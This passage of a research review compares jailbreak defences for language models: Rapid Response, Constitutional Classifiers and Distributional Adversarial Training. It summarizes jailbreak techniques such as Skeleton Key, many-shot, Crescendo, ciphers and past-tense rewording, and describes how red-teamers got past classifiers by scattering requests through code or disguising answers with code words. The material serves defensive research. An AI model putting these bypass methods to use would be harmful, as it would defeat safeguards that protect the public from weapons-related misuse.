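| Trained on the 20 strategies, then fixed | 12.7 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| Trained on the 20 strategies, still learning | 19.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The best attacker depends on the limit for over-refusal. If the defender may refuse at most 5% of the WildJailbreak look-alikes, only the version with the learning attacker qualifies. At a limit of 10%, the fixed attacker gives better protection, and at 15% the base model does. A limit on XSTest refusals would change the order again, since the defender trained against the fixed attacker refused more of those prompts than any other version.

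## Generating variants of known attacks and requests

A developer who has seen only one example of a new jailbreak has no pool to select from, but can have a language model write a thousand more like it. Language models can also reword harmful requests and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. These methods produce variants of attacks and requests that the developer already knows, whereas attackers trained by reinforcement learning search for new weaknesses. How much training on the variants helps against a new jailbreak family depends on how far the protection extends beyond the starting examples.

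### A thousand variants of one jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a model that resists them all. They gave a defence 1, 5 or 25 successful examples of each of six attack strategies, then tested it on new attacks that used either the same version of the strategy or an altered one.

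| Strategy | Version in the examples | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or Python script | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to answer everything and add warnings | Also tells it how to begin its response |
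| Many-shot | Puts many examples of compliance before the request | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

To make variants, Llama-3.1-70B received one example of an attack and a different harmful request. It summarized the attack's strategy, then wrote a new prompt using that strategy for the different request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy. The best of five defences was a prompt filter, Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat.

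With one example of each strategy, this defence cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same versions and by 93.6% for the altered ones, averaged over three chat models. Success rates generally fell further with more examples. A defence based on text patterns also did well on the same versions, but lost much more of its protection on the altered ones.

Peng and colleagues also changed the number of variants per strategy while keeping the training set the same size, by repeating prompts when there were too few. The success rate across all attacks fell from 12% with only the original examples to about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Longer training can't explain this gain, which probably came from the variety of the prompts. The choice of generator had a smaller effect. Across generators with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest than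 with the weakest, but a stronger generator did not always help.

Some of the variants were not attacks. When the generator was supposed to apply Skeleton Key to a request for bomb-making instructions, it instead wrote a request for a household device that would warn a community of an emergency. Judging by the size of the training set, Peng and colleagues seem to have kept such failures, which could teach the classifier to block harmless prompts. Keeping only the variants that draw a harmful response from a model would remove most of these failures.

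Refusals of WildChat prompts rose only slightly. However, the classifier had trained on WildChat, and Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to preserve the original refusal rate on the training data. Few WildChat prompts look like jailbreaks, so the classifier could also over-refuse harmless role-play or encoded text, as Akhi's detector did, without the test showing it.

The altered attacks are new versions of known strategies rather than held-out families. A classifier that has seen two codes may recognize a third simply because the prompt isn't ordinary text. The many-shot attack may be even easier to recognize. To get it past Llama Guard, Peng and colleagues added a sentence to each user message saying that the message was safe, and the classifier could learn to block prompts containing that sentence. A harder test would be to train on five of the strategies and attack with the sixth.

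There is also a delay between the first successful attack and the update that blocks it. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better against misuse that requires many harmful responses than against misuse that requires only one.

### Synthetic attacks from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers train on variants made before attackers have tried anything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) turned to classifiers partly because fine-tuning chat models on successful attacks had protected them unreliably in early experiments. For example, the protection did not always carry over from text to code.

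The method starts with a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless topics. For a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons, the harmful topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless topics include school chemistry and cooking. They also include unrelated crimes such as phishing, because this classifier only has to block help with chemical weapons.

A language model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes requests on all of these topics, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model filters out refusals. The developers then make more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt, and applying jailbreak techniques alone and in combination. They also add ordinary harmless text from contractors. The topic of each synthetic request largely determines its label, so people don't have to label each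 one.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses, then tested both on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

This test comes closer to a held-out family than those in *Rapid Response*, but it is easier than the corresponding test of refusal training because a new technique in the prompt can still lead to a familiar kind of response, which the second classifier may recognize. That classifier did better on the new techniques than on the old ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new techniques often made the chat model's answers worse, and therefore more suspicious. They also set the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have improved the result slightly.

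### More data, more techniques and harmless topics

Classifiers trained on larger subsets of the synthetic data caught substantially more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Adding more kinds of transformation generally helped too. The experiment on transformations used only a quarter of the full training data, so the improvement seems to come from variety and not just quantity. But it varied the number of transformations, not how they were chosen, so a developer limited to ten still doesn't know whether choosing them carefully would work better than picking them at random.

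Including harmless topics also raised robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers trained with and without them saw the same ordinary harmless text. The classifier has to stay below a fixed false-positive rate. If it separates school chemistry from weapons chemistry more clearly, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without blocking more harmless prompts. Removing harmless chemistry, harmful topics outside chemistry, or harmless topics outside chemistry made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads responses.

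For an early prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, which improved the classifiers. They left this data out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful topics, which made the labels noisy. They recommend filtering out generated attacks that fail to draw a harmful response from a model without safety training. The failure-based methods instead keep prompts that work on the model being trained.

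### Red-teaming the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on the great majority of harmful requests in an area. Participants tried to get a model guarded by the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The strongest reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that matched more of the grading criteria.

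The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

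Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses that attackers found in the earlier design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through computer code. Others had the chat model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". More training examples may not help with the second problem, because a classifier that receives only the response lacks the information needed to interpret the code words.

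Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the prompt and response together, and kept the same kind of synthetic training data. To save compute, their final system first applies a probe to the chat model's activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned classifier. The table counts attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

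| System | Successful attacks | Red-team queries | Successes per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

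Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The chat models also changed between systems, and the target questions and payments sometimes did too. The recipe for the training data stayed largely the same, so the table is mainly evidence about classifier design, not about which attacks to train on.

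Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper. But in the table, the older design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop in this direct comparison is just under a third.

The amount of data that helps seems to depend on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges, and using more did not improve it. A linear probe has far fewer weights than a fine-tuned language model, so it may gain less from additional examples. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Those red-teamers could still have used techniques that were in the training data, so this test does not hold out an attack family either.

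### Requests reworded in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2024 that simply rephrasing requests in the past tense could get past refusal training. For example, a model may refuse to explain how burglars open a certain kind of lock, but answer when asked how they opened such locks in the 1980s. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) cites this failure, along with translation into other languages, as evidence that adversarial training covers too little of ordinary language.

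They express the goal of adversarial training as minimizing

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here q is the distribution of prompts x and harmful responses y in natural language, δ is a change to the prompt from an allowed set Δ, and the loss 𝓛 is high when the model tends to give the harmful response. Training can fall short if the training prompts leave out much of q, or if the search misses the most damaging change to a prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked mostly on the search and neglected coverage of q.

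One of those methods, continuous adversarial training, makes the search cheap. A language model converts every token into a vector called an embedding before processing it. GCG has to find real tokens that work, while continuous adversarial training uses the gradient to change the embeddings directly, even if the new vectors match no token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta)$$

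For Llama-3-8B, the method takes 20 steps that raise this loss, making the harmful response more likely than the refusal. It then updates the model to lower the loss for the altered prompt. An additional term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before training. The procedure does not guarantee that the altered embeddings of a present-tense request x will resemble the same request in the past tense.

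Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) adds new prompts before making these changes. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document instead of only continuing from the end. Given a harmful response, the diffusion model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and ran them through the model they wanted to protect. They kept the 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful responses and used these 1,600 prompts for continuous adversarial training.

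The diffusion prompts were more varied than those from GCG. They also transferred better to other models, which supports the idea that they exploit widely shared weaknesses.

### Results by attack

The table gives, as percentages, attack success rates on 100 harmful requests and the share of XSTest prompts that each model answered. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words and altered characters, and the direct attack samples 1,000 responses to the plain request. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. MixAT is an earlier defence that combines embedding changes with attacks made of real tokens.

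| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | | | |
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
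| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | | | | |
| None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

An attacker who could try all five methods succeeded far less often against DAT than against the other defenses. DAT's two parts, training on diffusion prompts and continuous adversarial training, protect against different attacks. Training on the diffusion prompts without changing their embeddings reduced Inpainting's success rate on Llama from 98% to 23%, but left Best-of-N at 88%. Continuous adversarial training on its own had nearly the opposite result.

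However, DAT's overall advantage comes entirely from Inpainting, the method that also produced its training prompts. Without Inpainting, the combined success rate on Llama would be at most 10% against MixAT, the sum of its other four rates, and between 8% and 18% against DAT. On Qwen, the maximums are 7% for MixAT and 8% for DAT. Only DAT had trained on diffusion prompts, so Inpainting was a new attack family for the other defences. Hu and colleagues also did not test past-tense rewording or translation, the two failures that motivated DAT.

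DAT greatly increased over-refusal. After training, Llama and Qwen each answered 46.4% of XSTest prompts, down from 66.0% and 74.8% respectively. Continuous adversarial training increased over-refusal by the same amount on Llama and by less on Qwen. Llama's general ability changed little after DAT, but Qwen's score fell by 1.6 points on MMLU and by 3.5 points on a test of school science questions. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama with a range of settings, and report that DAT resisted Inpainting better than the other methods at similar levels of XSTest compliance.

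### Which generated prompts to keep

Two of Hu and colleagues' experiments vary the set of diffusion prompts. In the first, they trained Llama on 1 to 16 different prompts for each harmful behaviour. Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while the share of XSTest prompts the model answered stayed at about 40%. They trained every model for the same number of updates, so the improvement probably comes from variety, as it did in *Rapid Response*. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main results, possibly because this model also answered fewer harmless prompts.

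The second experiment compared the 16 most effective of the 1,000 candidate prompts with the 16 least effective. At equal compliance with harmless prompts, Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour was better than the 16 least effective, so prompt quality mattered more than the number of prompts in this experiment.

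This comparison lacks a random set of 16 prompts. The worst 16 of 1,000 generated prompts are a very weak baseline because they may be garbled or unrelated to the harmful response. Random prompts would show whether a developer needs to find the best candidates or only to avoid the worst. Finding the best 16 takes considerably more compute, because it requires running and scoring 100,000 prompts. Gupta and colleagues' hardest jailbreaks had only a small advantage over random ones at equal over-refusal.

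### Average risk and the worst prompt

Hu and colleagues justify the diffusion prompts with a bound on the difference between two risks. One is the average loss over natural prompts, and the other, R_diff, is the average over prompts from the diffusion model:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The number ε measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. If this distance is 0.05 for a given harmful response, turning one distribution into the other means moving 5% of the probability between prompts. Each move changes the loss by at most 2M, from −M to M, so the average loss changes by at most 0.05 × 2M. Averaging over all harmful responses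 gives the bound.

The bound may be too loose to be useful. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε, and it could easily be close to 1, because small differences in word probabilities between two distributions add up over a long prompt. The bound would then be about 2M, which is the largest possible difference between any two averages that lie between −M and M. The loss also has no natural maximum, so M exists only if the developer caps the loss. The bound applies to the full distribution of diffusion prompts, but DAT trains on 1,600 prompts filtered for effectiveness.

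Even a tight bound would apply to the average prompt, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose one in 100,000 harmful prompts uses a certain cipher, and the model always answers it. The cipher adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average attack success rate. A diffusion model that never writes the cipher could match the natural distribution almost perfectly. If 1,600 prompts were drawn at random from that distribution, there would be a 1.6% chance that any of them used the cipher. But an attacker who knows the cipher succeeds every time. If the attacker then publishes it, the cipher may become common, and the distribution used in training will no longer describe what attackers do.

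Maximizing over δ does not remove this problem, because the search starts from the training prompts and takes a limited number of steps. Keeping the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 moves training closer to the worst case, but only among the prompts the diffusion model generates.

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DAT on attacks that differ more from DAT's training prompts, including translated requests and CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task. They compared DAT with their own method and with targeted latent adversarial training, which pushes the model's internal activations toward a fixed harmful response. The first three columns show the average harmfulness of the responses, from 0 to 100. The last shows the percentage of prompts refused on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

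| Training | TAP | Translation | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| None | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted latent training | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| DAT | 7.7 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free training | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| None | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted latent training | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
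| DAT | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free training | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

DAT more than halved the scores for translated requests, one of the failures Hu and colleagues wanted to fix. But targeted latent training did almost as well without diffusion prompts. Neither method helped much against CodeChameleon, and DAT also nearly tripled refusals of OR-Bench prompts on both models. Chen and colleagues ran these comparisons to promote a competing method and used their own training setup, so DAT might do better if its developers tuned it.

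Their method, target-free training, tries to cover more kinds of harmful behaviour without generating any jailbreaks. It learns 512 directions for shifting the model's activations in an early layer. The training objective favours directions whose effects on a later layer are large, consistent across harmful requests, and different from those of the other directions. Some directions made the model respond with code, others with role-play or in another language. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests while these shifts are applied. Training the model to refuse even when pushed toward writing code may explain the much lower CodeChameleon scores.

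Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen on only the 64 most dissimilar directions and found that this made it as robust as training on all 512. They take this as evidence that variety matters more than number. They did not test 64 directions chosen at random from the 512, which might have worked as well because the objective had already pushed all 512 to differ.
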